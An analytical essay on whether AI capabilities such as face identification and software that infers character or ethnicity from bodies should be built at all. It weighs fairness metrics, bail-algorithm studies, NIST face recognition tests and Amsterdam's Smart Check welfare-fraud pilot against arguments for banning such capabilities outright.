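# Whether some AI capabilities should be built at all

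## What accuracy and bias tests measure, and what they leave out

People disagree about whether developers should build certain AI capabilities at all, such as picking one face out of millions, predicting who will join a protest, or making a sexual picture of a person who never posed for one. Most research on harmful AI starts with a system that already exists or that someone has decided to build. Researchers then measure how often the system errs and whether its errors harm some groups more than others. These tests are useful, but a system can do well on all of them and still do something that nobody ought to do to people. Some researchers, engineers and lawyers have therefore concluded that people should object before such a system exists. Surveillance provides the clearest examples, because a government has to find its critics before it can punish them.

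A capability is something an AI system can do, such as identifying a stranger from a photograph, regardless of who uses it or why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a large expert survey of the science, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform "and how competently it can perform them". An engineer who makes face identification more accurate has therefore built more of the capability. The report defines a system as one or more AI models combined with whatever else they need for practical work, such as a user interface. A use is what someone does with a capability for a particular purpose. Police may run the same software to find a lost child or the organiser of a march, which are two uses of one capability.

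Face identification means matching one face against many stored faces to find out who someone is. When a phone unlocks for its owner, it only checks a claimed identity.

### The standard measures

Face identification sorts people into those it flags and those it does not, and the measures for judging this kind of sorting are old and simple. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan set them out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They use Y for whether a person actually belongs to the group sought (1 if so, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the system's prediction.

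Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, P(Ŷ = Y). It misleads when the thing sought is rare. The textbook's example is a program that predicts, for every individual, no fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It will be right about almost everyone, and it is worthless. So engineers usually split accuracy into two rates:

- Hit rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = people correctly flagged ÷ all people who should be flagged
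- False positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people who should not be flagged

The upright bar means "given that". The hit rate also goes by the names "true positive rate" and "recall".

A face identification system gives each comparison a similarity score, and the operator chooses the score above which a comparison counts as a match. Lowering that threshold catches more of the people on the list, but it also flags more people who merely look like them. For this reason NIST, the US standards institute whose tests the biometrics industry uses to rank products, reports both missed matches and false matches in its fingerprint evaluation and calls a hit rate alone "inadequate to fully represent accuracy".

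A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's outputs or errors across groups of people. Researchers have proposed dozens. A common one requires equal error rates, and Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro gave it the name "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). With A for the group a person belongs to, a system meets the standard for groups a and b if both of these hold:

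- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b), which makes the hit rates equal
- P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b), which makes the false positive rates equal

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which an orange group has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while a blue group has 0.4 for both. The system fails on both counts because the rates differ between the groups. If the flag were a loan offer, blue borrowers who would repay would be refused more often than orange ones, and blue borrowers who would not repay would be offered loans more often. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan defend the metric, arguing that it makes people look at who is harmed by mistakes and gives developers a reason to collect better data on the groups their system serves badly.

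Vendors now advertise their results on accuracy and bias tests. In August 2026, the French biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's face identification benchmark, which included a search through 12 million identities. It also reported a top-tier place for fairness, judged by false positives.

All of these formulas depend on Y, the record of who should be flagged. The person running the test supplies Y, and the formulas cannot show whether anyone should be flagged at all.

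### An invented demonstration

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people attend a demonstration, and 200 of them are on a government's list of its critics. Cameras film the crowd, and the police run the faces through System A, which has a hit rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. It finds 120 of the 200 critics and wrongly flags 98 of the other 9,800 people.

Suppose also that 2,000 of the demonstrators belong to an ethnic minority, including half the critics. An auditor compares the two groups and finds that System A wrongly flagged 57 of the 1,900 minority demonstrators who were not on the list, or 3%, against 41 of the 7,900 others, or about 0.5%. It also found 70 of the 100 minority critics but only 50 of the 100 other critics. The system clearly fails the test of equal error rates, and the auditor criticizes it in a report. The vendor gathers more photographs and retrains the system.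 The new version, System B, has a hit rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01% in both groups.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Equal error rates across groups | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| Critics found | 120 | 198 |
| Critics missed | 80 | 2 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 98 | about 1 |

Every standard measure has improved, and 78 more critics are exposed to punishment.

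System B is an improvement for some 97 bystanders, who are no longer flagged because of a resemblance, and the total number of people flagged falls from 218 to 199. But the lower total alone doesn't show progress, because the critics had done nothing wrong either. The phrase "false positive" presupposes true positives, people whom it is right to flag, and here there are none. The 80 critics whom System A missed are recorded as errors in the table, but they got home because of those errors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note a related confusion in the terms. A "positive" is good news for the person concerned in hiring but bad news in a search for risky people, so a false negative means a lost chance in one setting and a lucky escape in the other.

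System B is also plausible. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that by July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC was finding 99.85% of the people it should have found in NIST's face identification tests. Identifying people in a moving crowd, with hats, masks and bad light, is harder than matching mugshots, so a 99% hit rate in the street remains an assumption. But these are engineering problems of a kind that engineers are good at solving.

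### A Mulching Proposal

The classic demonstration of the same point is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal*, in which Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) pose as consultants to an imaginary company. The company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into food to address both population ageing and food shortages. Volunteers have run short, so it uses an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, a computer vision program that picks out those who look older than 60, and drones that fetch them. Focus groups dislike the plan, and the company asks for ethical advice.

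The three consultants apply their field's usual framework, "Fairness, Accountability and Transparency", in earnest. To test fairness, they assemble 900 images of employees and their relatives, who have consented through their employment contracts, and compare 30 groups defined by race and gender. The system selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender and 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The authors call this clearly unacceptable because a fair algorithm must lack racial and gender bias. The company's engineers then add the photographs and social data of 3,000 more people, mostly women, transgender people and people of colour, after which the selection rates range from 41.2% to 56.9%.

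The two tables repay a second look. The rate for white men has not moved at all. It is 44.6% before the correction and 44.6% after it, while the rate for each of the other 29 groups has gone up. Averaged over the 30 groups, the share of people selected for slurry rises from 9% to about 50%. The consultants have achieved fairness entirely by mulching more people. (Strictly speaking, the tables compare how often the system selects each group, which is a different fairness metric from equal error rates, although the authors set out to check false positives and negatives. The moral survives the switch.)

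"A Mulching Proposal" also adds accountability and transparency to its fictional system for turning elderly people into slurry. The drone gives each person ten seconds to dispute the decision with a human operator and provides the full list of variables, including the number of birthday cards received from relatives. Families learn the serial numbers of the products that contain their relative and have 30 days to appeal. If they win, the company supplies another elderly person of equal or greater wholesomeness at a discount.

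Keyes and colleagues write as consultants throughout, so they present their conclusion as objections that "some researchers" might raise. One objection is that the audit treated every problem as a fault of implementation, to be fixed with more data or a better procedure, and did not consider that killing old people might be wrong in principle. As the paper puts it, "they're making people into sausage". The other objections are that working with the company gave it scientific respectability, and that the approach reduced ethics to a checklist for technicians. The consultants reply that if their framing were insufficient, the field's framework would be insufficient as well, and that would be too depressing to contemplate.

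"A Mulching Proposal" is very effective satire, but it proves less than its admirers may want. Nobody defends mulching the elderly, so the paper never needs to explain why it is wrong or how to settle a case on which decent people differ, such as face identification. Few fairness researchers, moreover, think a clean audit is enough to justify a system. The satire does show that how evenly a system selects people gives no information about whether it should select anyone, and that an honest auditor who carefully follows the usual checklist can make a bad system considerably worse.

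### Legitimacy and fairness

The mulching audit left out what Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call legitimacy, which concerns whether an institution is entitled to use such a system on people at all. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of their textbook, they distinguish this from fairness in the sense of "the relative treatment of different groups". System B is fair in that narrower sense, but its legitimacy depends on whether a government is entitled to pick its critics out of a crowd.

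They argue that legitimacy comes first. If an institution is fundamentally unjust, debating how evenly it spreads its injustice wastes everyone's time at best, and at worst props the institution up by making it look reformed. In their example of facial analysis, narrowing the gap in error rates between racial groups does not answer people who fear that someone will use the technology to oppress them. They think the wrong debate happens so often because campaigners who thought a system illegitimate tended to attack its bias, which is easier to demonstrate. Companies then found that they could fix the bias fairly cheaply and leave the larger complaint unanswered. In the invented demonstration, campaigners have a strong case when they protest that System A wrongly flags minority bystanders nearly six times as often as others, but the vendor can respond by offering System B without addressing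 whether the system is legitimate.

Accuracy still has some bearing on legitimacy. Even excellent accuracy cannot justify a system whose purpose is wrong, but a system with a decent purpose can be too inaccurate to use. The textbook's example is software that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. Typical models score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and some families lose a child to foster care because of a wrong prediction. If the predictions were random, everyone would call the practice cruel. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan leave open how accurate they must be before an agency may act on them.

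A system's purpose is often hard to see because the system works towards a measurable target that stands in for its owner's goal. The chapter discusses a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit because its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, and less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The usual explanation is that the developers picked a poor stand-in for medical need and should pick a better one. The chapter suggests that the health system may instead have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target matched the goal and the goal deserved the objection. Refining the system would then not answer the objection, just as compiling a list of government critics more carefully would not make the list acceptable.

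The chapter doesn't reject automated decisions in general. It expresses little concern about software that detects credit card fraud, since a mistake costs the customer little and the bank bears most of the loss. Where the stakes for people are high, the chapter puts the burden on the institution, especially when it practises predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. The institution must show how its target relates to goals "that all stakeholders can agree on", test the accuracy of the system it actually runs, and give people a way to contest or change the outcome. The demand for agreed goals rules out the demonstration, since the critics are stakeholders. Taken literally, it would also rule out much tax enforcement, and political theorists have long disagreed about what makes power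 over people legitimate.

The textbook treats legitimacy as a property of a use, in which a particular institution makes decisions about particular people for a purpose. This leaves open whether a capability should be built, because a capability has no single user. A developer might build System B for a city that searches only for missing children, and a later government or another customer could load a different list. The serious disagreement is over whether that possibility counts against writing the software in the first place.

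### How the question reached the field

Before 2019 this was mostly a concern of critics at the edge of the research community. That November, in the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, the law professor Frank Pasquale described a first wave of researchers who had exposed errors and bias and worked to improve existing systems. A second wave had begun to ask whether anyone should use those systems at all, and who should govern them if so. Pasquale thought the two groups were allies for now but would clash later, for example if one wanted to add more minority faces to a database and the other objected that this would put more people under surveillance. In Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, he asked whether the anti-apartheid movement could have developed if South Africa had possessed the technology that Beijing now deploys in Xinjiang, a concern that equal error rates would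 have done little to address.

Two months later, in January 2020, the field's own conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held a session on the question in its main hall in Barcelona. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) explained that they had organised the session of that name because campaigners were pressing for moratoria on face recognition, technology workers were protesting against their employers' contracts under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt, and researchers trained in machine learning had rarely discussed how to justify not building something. The organisers wanted to know what values should guide such a decision and who should make it, given that engineers who raise concerns typically have no say. They also asked what comes after a moratorium, and whether it is "even possible to regulate a technology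 out of existence". Speakers came from universities, Facebook, OpenAI and Google's Jigsaw unit, and audience members could join the discussion by taking an empty chair.

One of the speakers, the robotics researcher De'Aira Bryant, talked about schools that were considering face and emotion recognition to monitor their pupils. Her slide, in the deck that Barocas and colleagues put together, was titled "When Not to Deploy (Yet)". The "yet" suggests an objection that might lapse once the technology or the rules improve. Six months later, the linguist Rachael Tatman gave a keynote to language technology researchers that did not present its objections as temporary. In *What I Won't Build*, Tatman (2020) recalled that she had started out believing language technology should work equally well for everyone, and said that narrowing gaps in accuracy now mattered less to her than whether a system should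 exist. The things she would not help build included surveillance tools and software that infers people's race or politics without their volunteering it. Her examples of such software included a 2017 paper of her own.

People have since taken four positions on whether some capabilities should be built. Some would keep improving the systems and regulate their use by law, since the same capability can serve good ends and bad. Others hold that a few capabilities are wrong to build, however well they work. A third group would require developers to show, before they start, that a capability is worth building and that it can do what they claim. A fourth would weigh the benefits and harms of each capability, with no presumption for or against building it.

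## The view that systems should be improved and their use regulated

People who want to improve AI systems and regulate their use point out that humans already make the decisions these systems would make. Judges decide who waits for trial in jail, and caseworkers decide which welfare claims look suspicious. These people make mistakes and sometimes discriminate, so the fair test of a machine is whether it does better than they do. Supporters of this view add that engineers can measure and repair a machine's faults, which has proved hard to do with judges. They also think that a ban would sacrifice real benefits, and that harm comes from particular uses, which legislators can restrict without banning the capability itself.

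Someone can hold this view and still think that most systems now in use are bad, because the view claims only that improving them is better than abandoning them.

### Judges compared with an algorithm

The argument from human error is strong in the criminal courts, because researchers have studied judges for decades. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan call the justice system "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research behind such complaints. Asylum judges differ enormously even when courts assign cases at random. In a 1975 study, judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

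Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm in a 2018 study of bail, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. The law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so each decision rested, at least officially, on a prediction. The researchers trained the algorithm on past cases to make the same prediction. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

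The comparison was difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers also could not assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, since a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that was not in the file. They could address much of this problem because the courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the records show how those people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions.

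The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest. In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. A second model that only imitated the judges also did better than they did, apparently because it left out some of their inconsistency.

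"Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, which is less serious than the word suggests. But a cut in jailing close to 41.9% would keep a great many unconvicted people out of jail, and reformers can fairly ask opponents of such algorithms why those people should be held.

Results from working courts are much less impressive. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment in only some bail cases. The assessment was a simple points system based on age and criminal history. Across 1,891 cases, seeing its recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it but did not change the rate of mistaken decisions. On its own, the assessment tended to do worse than the judge because it recommended cash bail for more people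 who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied other judges and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This is compatible with the Dane County result, because algorithms differ in quality and even a good prediction changes little if the judge ignores it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The evidence that judges err is solid, but the large gains from replacing their predictions have been shown only in simulations.

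### Repairing face analysis

The best-known case of repair began with an audit. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections were poorly suited to finding a racial gap, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. The researchers therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The three products guessed correctly for 88% to 94% of the faces overall, but their error rates differed sharply by group:

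| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall figure could have called its product ready for market. Poor photographs did not fully explain the gap. Among the South African portraits, which had the most consistent pose and lighting, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

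Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the same vendors again for a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*. The vendors had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Public exposure seems to have prompted these improvements, but it may have had less effect on companies that had not been audited. *Saving Face* (2020) reports October 2019 tests of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Clarifai, the only one without an earlier public audit, had notably larger gaps in guessing gender. One company is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that vendors fix the problems outsiders measure.

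Guessing gender is a different task from identifying faces, and the main evidence on identification comes from NIST. In 2019 NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The gaps between groups were much larger for false positives than for missed matches, and NIST found them in many algorithms but not all. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasizes that six suppliers had identification algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, and argues that nobody could have achieved this if bias were inherent in the technology. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but its inference is sound, since even one such system shows that large gaps are avoidable.

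NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, whose results date from March 2025, explains where the errors come from. Bad lighting and badly aimed cameras cause missed matches, which better photography can reduce. False matches occur even between pristine photographs, and one cause is training the algorithm on too few faces from a particular group. To compare groups, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall, then finds the best and worst rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and both sexes.

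NIST warns that such gaps matter more in large searches. If a system searches by making N separate comparisons, each with a false match rate of f, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at one in ten million and a million stored faces, that chance is about 10%. For a group whose rate is three times as high, it is about 26%. (Some search algorithms work differently, so NIST says that their group differences need separate tests.)

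Accuracy is still improving. IDEMIA cut its errors in identifying visa photographs by more than 40% between its 2025 and 2026 submissions to NIST, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), which relays the company's own account. Grother of NIST, in slides with data up to 2026, describes "broad durable gains" and lists the use of old algorithms as a risk. Error rates still differ between demographic groups in newer tests. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that in seven openly available systems, the highest false-match rate for any group was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest. In another system the ratio was 8.7, with the highest rate for Indian faces and the lowest for White faces. Developers can evidently make improvements, but a police force can't assume that the product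 it is buying has them.

### Regulating the use

Some critics object that a more accurate system can do more harm in the wrong hands. Reformers agree, and want the law to prevent that harm. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and bad matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts. The ban stopped this use without affecting others, such as passport checks. Legislators have also set rules in advance. New York City forbids employers to screen staff with AI unless they audit it for bias, and the EU's AI Act bans some practices and requires high-risk systems to be registered. Courts have ruled on police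 face recognition as well.

Reformers see a drawback in going further and banning whole capabilities. In October 2023, Amsterdam's city government told its auditors that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). It mentioned cars that scan the streets to check whether drivers have paid for parking, and early help for residents at risk of serious debt. Few critics want to ban these uses, but they show why an objection to "algorithms" in general is too broad.

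Regulation often arrives late. By March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. Police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant. Reformers would say that a better algorithm or a stricter rule about evidence could have prevented this, and they are probably right. Their view is harder to defend when a government doesn't want restraint. In the invented demonstration, the government that uses System B to find its critics also writes the law on face identification.

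### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried the reformers' method on Smart Check, its welfare fraud detection system, which officials began designing in 2019. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm for finding fraud in child care benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 Dutch parents. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

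When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check would take over the initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection.

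The safeguards were extensive. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm whose reasoning people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, but left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. Officials assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and published a description of the model in the national Algorithm Register under *Researchworthiness*. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. They would be trained not to trust the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

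The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also said the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

Officials had to pick a fairness metric, and they chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that analysed the code and results, says the first model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found roughly the opposite bias,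 with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose claims had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the rest, it did the reverse. The model now wrongly flagged both groups almost equally, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

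The correction widened another gap, however, because parents now suffered even more wrongful flags relative to other applicants. It also increased the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If p is the share of a group whose claims merit investigation, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate, then:

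False discovery rate = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + hp]

Suppose that h is 0.7 and f is 0.3 for everyone. In a group where p is 0.4, 39% of the flags are wrong, while in a group where p is 0.6, only 22% are. Treating the groups equally on one measure therefore means treating them unequally on the other, and better engineering cannot settle which measure matters more.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and a flag could now have consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding problems. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones.

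Part of the failure was ordinary bad calibration. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this with a higher threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Lighthouse's figures are weaker because privacy law required the city to run the tests itself, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

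The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Reformers can count this as a success. The city set its standards beforehand, ran a limited trial and stopped when the model failed to meet them. The model would have passed on the earlier tests, and its entry in the Algorithm Register still lists among its advantages that it treats people more equally and selects better than staff do. Reformers can also challenge those who celebrated the end of the project, because Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model,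 points out that returning to them was also a decision. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thinks the tests addressed the wrong problem. He doubts that a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Even a system that made no errors could not answer that objection, or the Participation Council's complaint about fundamental rights. The consultation let welfare recipients trim the list of variables but did not let them refuse the system, and elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month planned for its launch. Procedural safeguards may not persuade people who object to the system itself. A study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised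 their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

The critics are right that the tests never settled whether to score claimants. Groot Wassink stopped the project because of bias, so if the pilot had shown none, Smart Check would probably have gone into service over the Council's objections. But de Zwart objects to this use of scoring and has suggested another, an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would also make predictions about residents from their personal data, and reformers could support building it.

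## The view that some capabilities are wrong however well they work

Some critics go further than de Zwart and reject a whole capability, regardless of how it is used or how accurate it becomes. In a 2018 essay, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called face recognition "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented" and demanded a total ban. In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019) quotes the essay with approval but thinks the problems go deeper. Selinger and Hartzog (2020) concluded in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* that "there is no future in which we are, on whole, better off" with the technology.

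People who hold this categorical view object to a few capabilities, mainly face identification and software that infers ethnicity, sexuality or character from people's bodies. They need not oppose AI or cameras in general. They give several reasons, often in the same article, and a reason that rules out one of these capabilities may not rule out another.

### When better accuracy does more harm

The programmer Nabil Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, raised the issue a year before *Gender Shades* appeared. Joy Buolamwini had found that face-detecting software did not register her face until she put on a white mask. *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) sympathised with her but asked who would benefit from software that could reliably identify Black people. Baltimore's police had already used face recognition to find people who took part in the unrest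 after Freddie Gray's death in custody. Hassein expected oppressors to run most large systems for the foreseeable future and saw no reason to help them recognise Black people more accurately. He thought that being hard to recognise might meanwhile bring Black people "some temporary advantages".

The claim that errors protect people is doubtful, because the larger gaps that NIST found were in false matches, which lead police to the wrong person. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his young daughters and held him for almost 30 hours. He had good reason to want a better algorithm, but Selinger and Hartzog report that he said even accurate software would not make him willing to have his daughters' faces in a government database. He feared that police might come for them because a camera had recorded them at a protest. His objection supports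 Hassein's conclusion without assuming that errors protect anyone.

In 2018, Powles and Nissenbaum made a more general case in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that collecting more faces of women of colour to repair a system's bias "merely co-opts designers in perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification". They also suspected that companies gain by admitting to bias, because it then looks like one more problem that comes with progress and that experts can manage, and the spread of the systems starts to look inevitable. They complained that the bias debate left no room to ask whether anyone should build these systems, but they did not argue that any particular capability was wrong.

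Selinger and Hartzog think perfectly accurate face recognition might be more dangerous than the flawed kind, because people in power would find it irresistible and use it more often. If so, accuracy increases the harm in two ways, since each search finds more of the people sought and officials run more searches. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to fight bias in software, similarly warns on its *Facial recognition technology* page that the risks of face surveillance "increase as the technology becomes more accurate".

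The researcher Chelsea Barabas heard a version of this complaint after her team planned a tool in 2016 for checking the accuracy and bias of bail algorithms. In *Refusal in Data Ethics*, Barabas (2022) recalls that community organisers declined to help design it. They said the main problem was a punitive courtroom culture, which a more accurate score for defendants would not change. The team instead applied prediction to judges, using court data to estimate the risk that a judge would unlawfully jail someone before trial.

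None of this proves that a capability shouldn't exist. More accurate face identification helps a government find its critics, but it is also less likely to misidentify people like Williams. Critics need a further argument to rule out the capability itself, and they have three.

### The argument from purpose

Some tools seem wrong to make because of what they are for. Spelled out for software that detects an ethnic minority, the argument runs:

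1. It is wrong to persecute people for their ethnicity.
2. It is wrong to knowingly make a tool whose only realistic function is to help someone do this.
3. A detector of one minority, made for a police force that persecutes that minority, has no other realistic function.
4. So it is wrong to make the detector, and improving its accuracy makes things worse.

Few people would reject the first two premises. The dispute is over the third, which is false for any capability that also has a legitimate use. The argument is therefore the most persuasive of the three, but it covers the fewest capabilities.

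### The argument from degrading treatment

Physiognomy is the practice of judging people's character from their appearance. The Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the eighteenth century, and phrenologists later judged character from the shape of the skull. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that some AI companies and researchers have revived physiognomy. They use the term "physiognomic AI" for software that infers or ranks such things as people's character, abilities, race or future from their bodies or behaviour. HireVue's software, for example, had been used to interview millions of job applicants. It analysed their faces until the company dropped that feature in 2021, and it continued to analyse their intonation afterwards.

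Stark and Hutson call such software useless as well as unjust, but these are separate charges. The moral charge has to hold even for software that works:

1. It is wrong to treat people as though their bodies settled their character or worth, even if they lose nothing else by it.
2. Software that infers character or worth from bodies treats people this way every time it runs.
3. It is wrong to build something that nobody can use without wronging people.
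4. So it is wrong to build this software.

Error rates appear nowhere in these premises, so neither better data nor equal treatment can answer them. Safeguards cannot either. Stark and Hutson compare human review of such software to hiring a supervisor for the people who measure skulls. They are equally unimpressed by the hope that a machine might judge people more fairly than a biased human, because phrenologists in the early twentieth century also believed that they were removing bias from the courts. (That comparison is unfair to the bail algorithms that reformers defend, which work from a defendant's record and not from the shape of anyone's jaw.)

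Stark's earlier article applies the charge to all face recognition. In his view, its fundamental problem is that it attaches "numerical values to the human face at all". The software measures a face, reduces it to a pattern and compares the pattern with others. Drawing on the surveillance scholar Simone Browne, he argues that officials and scientists have long defined and ranked races by sorting bodies by numbers in this way. He concludes that face recognition would push even a society without racism towards racism.

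Stark's argument goes too far. He grants that racism always reduces people to a few features but that not every such reduction is racist, and a phone can check its owner's face without assigning the owner a race. He also supports his forecast about societies with theory, without comparing any societies.

A harmless example also casts doubt on the second premise. A writer for McGill University tried an app that claims to read character from a selfie, and it described him as "a bear" and a watchful guardian with a face like Dwight Eisenhower's. He calls the idea behind it pseudoscience but admits he was pleased. The app did just what Stark and Hutson condemn, yet it is hard to say that it wronged someone who chose to use it and enjoyed the result. An employer who ran the same software on applicants would be doing something much worse. Whether the software degrades people seems to depend partly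 on how it is used, including who is judging them and whether they agreed to it. Defenders of the premise can reply that hardly anyone will pay to develop such software for amusement alone, but that reply relies on a prediction about the market.

### The argument from weak institutions

Hartzog and Selinger rely mainly on a prediction of their own. They don't claim that every search for a face is wrong. They claim that nobody will manage to confine the searches to acceptable ones:

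1. Some capabilities would do grave harm if governments and companies used them freely.
2. No laws, courts or company policies that people can realistically expect will keep these capabilities within safe bounds for long.
3. The harm from uses that escape control will outweigh the good from uses that stay within it.
4. So nobody should build these capabilities, and governments should ban those that exist.

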